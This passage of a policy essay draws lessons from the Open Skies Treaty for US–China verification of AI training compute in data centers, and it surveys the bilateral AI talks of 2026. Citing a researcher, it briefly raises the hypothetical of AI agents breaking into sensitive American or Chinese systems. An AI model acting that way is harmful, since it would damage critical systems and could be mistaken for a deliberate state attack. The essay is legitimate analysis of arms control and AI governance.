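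The treaty's rule that transfers best is that the host's officials are present. American officers who objected to the flights worried mostly about legal cameras and did not claim to have found hidden ones. Filterability would give the host of an AI data center rights like those of the flight monitors. Its engineers could examine each device before installation, record everything that left the device, and keep a copy. The observers would also have to examine each device, since a host with sole access could tamper with it. To prevent tampering, the treaty used covers over the sensors and seals on the film, which both sides checked.

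A flight monitor under the treaty could see where the aircraft was and which sensors were running, but nobody can see what a processor is calculating. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers do not yet know how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Until they do, a host may have to rely partly on the supplier's word.

Inspectors could also be stationed permanently at data centers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every departing truck for banned missiles. Their presence was easier to accept because they had a narrow question to answer. Checking whether anyone has removed chips from a data center is a similarly narrow task, but finding out what the chips are computing is a broader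 one.

The rule that gave every member the images worked well for pictures of tanks, especially for countries without satellites. It would work poorly for data center records, which could contain commercial and military secrets. Members could instead share the findings, along with evidence that the monitoring equipment had worked properly. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends starting with bilateral oversight, between governments and laboratories, while preparing for wider institutions. Only two countries would then hold the data, and the others would have to trust them.

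In 2020, Russia feared that members would pass pictures to the United States after it left the treaty. Sharing findings would not remove this problem, because a government can pass on a finding as easily as a photograph. But a report that a training run stayed below a limit would be much less useful to an outsider than a complete set of logs.

### Changing the rules and leaving

The switch from film to digital cameras needed only the agreement of the Open Skies Consultative Commission, not an amendment to the treaty. Even so, nine years passed between the first mention of digital sensors in the commission's documents and the tests of Russia's cameras in 2016.

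That would be far too long for a limit on AI training, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year (a round number for illustration), it would fall by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. A run of 10^24 operations would then produce a model as capable as one that had needed 2 × 10^28 operations when the members set the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows members to change the thresholds and limits how many states must agree, but the United States or China could presumably still block a change.

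The treaty's consensus rule also caused trouble with new equipment, because the United States alone was able to hold up Russia's Tu-214ON. An AI agreement could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless both sides agreed to stop. A deadlock would then tighten the threshold instead of leaving it to become obsolete. Governments might hesitate to accept such a schedule for technology they cannot predict. Daley suggests that technical experts from both sides begin joint tests before negotiating positions harden. The seismologists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, so he wants shorter cycles.

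The treaty's six months' notice of withdrawal gave the remaining members no real leverage, and because of the pandemic they learned little from flights over Russia while they waited. In an AI agreement, a notice period would be meant to give the other side time to respond. xAI needed about eight months to get its first chips running at Colossus 2, so a state that gave six months' notice would have trouble building a large new site before its obligations ended. But it could start a banned run on its existing chips within hours of switching off the monitors, so the notice would be worth little unless monitoring continued until the last day. The treaty's experience also points to a need for rules on old data. The members of an AI agreement would have to decide in advance who keeps the records, and who controls the jointly verified data center, after one of them leaves.

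### Data centers in third countries

The treaty opened its members' territory to observation flights, regardless of who owned the installations there. Russia could therefore photograph an American base in Germany, a member, but not one in the Philippines, which had not joined.

AI computing raises the same problem in a more complicated form, because a company can use chips in another country without owning them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the restrictions covered Chinese organizations that rented computing capacity in overseas data centers. Washington evidently worries about chips that China rents as well as those it owns.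 Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Such a ban would reduce the problem in the future but would not remove existing sites.

If an agreement covered only American and Chinese territory, either country could easily evade it by using data centers elsewhere. Daley accepts that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Those states could join and open their data centers to inspectors, as European members of the Open Skies Treaty let Russian aircraft fly over American bases on their territory. Alternatively, the United States and China could each be responsible for the chips that their own companies own or rent. This looks simpler because it needs only two signatures, but inspectors would still need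 the host country's permission to enter. A single data center might also have an owner, an operator and a customer from three different countries.

The history of Open Skies suggests that an AI monitoring agreement should include the countries that host large data centers. A member of Open Skies that refused a flight had to explain why to all the others, but a host outside the agreement would owe nobody an explanation. Hosts would want something in return for joining. Small European members of Open Skies got images of Russia, but the Gulf states and other hosts may have little interest in records from data centers in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft proposes offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Founding members should also not be able to veto new ones, as Turkey did to keep Cyprus out of Open Skies.

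Including host countries in an agreement creates a difficulty if one of the rivals leaves. If the United States left, Chinese inspectors could still visit American-owned data centers in the remaining member states, and Washington might press those governments to refuse. In 2020 Russia accused the United States of pressing European members to refuse flights over American bases. Other members denied it, but a dispute over data centers would probably go the same way.

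### Objections to the comparison

A photograph of a tank is good evidence that the tank exists, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that governments make a "category error" when they treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and the two countries compete over inputs such as computing, chip factories and talent. This is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could measure how dangerous a country's AI is, but a weaker reason not to count chips, because computing is one of the inputs NIPP names.

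Even a perfect record of training would miss some new abilities because, as Daley points out, reasoning models can gain them by using more computing when they answer a question. He therefore treats training compute as a useful warning indicator for now and expects what is monitored to change. Observation flights were similarly limited, since they could not show what Moscow intended.

A harder problem, which Daley stresses, is that the leader has little incentive to accept monitoring. NIPP argues that China gains from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers concede that their plan would give up the American lead. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that small gives Washington a reason to want warning of what China is doing, but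 also a reason to keep racing if it believes six months could be decisive.

Open Skies suggests that a country can agree to be observed even if it expects to learn less than its rival. The United States did so in 1992, mainly for the sake of stability and its allies. American allies would have a similar interest in knowing what AI data centers China is building. But the United States left the treaty once its officials thought Russia was gaining too much, so such consent may not last.

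The treaty may also have failed for political reasons that no rule could have fixed. New START, the last binding agreement that gave the United States and Russia insight into each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). Unlike Open Skies, it limited weapons and relied on inspections on the ground. Since the two agreements had such different rules and ended within a few years of each other, bad relations are a likelier common cause than flaws in their rules. If so, comparing the treaty's rules with those proposed for AI would not help much to predict whether an AI agreement would survive a crisis between the United States and China.

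The rules still affected how much damage the quarrels did. A different quota rule could have kept flights going in 2018 even with the dispute between Russia and Georgia unresolved. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* gives another reason to work on rules before relations improve. It recommends building an incomplete verification system first, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Open Skies members do something similar when they fly over Bosnia, where they learn little but keep the procedures in use.

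### Where American–Chinese talks stand

The United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese text refers to AI, but both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

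Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche's example of AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese systems. The government responsible would have to persuade the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. An incident channel would carry that assurance quickly but would not help the other side check it, which is the purpose of observation.

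On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, preserve human control, and create a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces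 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

VOA reports that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but that he also said at the Shenzhen summit that "we have to watch it". On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

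The monitoring Washington has arranged since then is domestic. On 3 December, the White House said six American companies had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The auditors would work for the companies, and China has no part in the arrangement. By early December 2026, neither government had announced any agreement to let the other observe its data centers, whether with aircraft, inspectors or monitoring devices.
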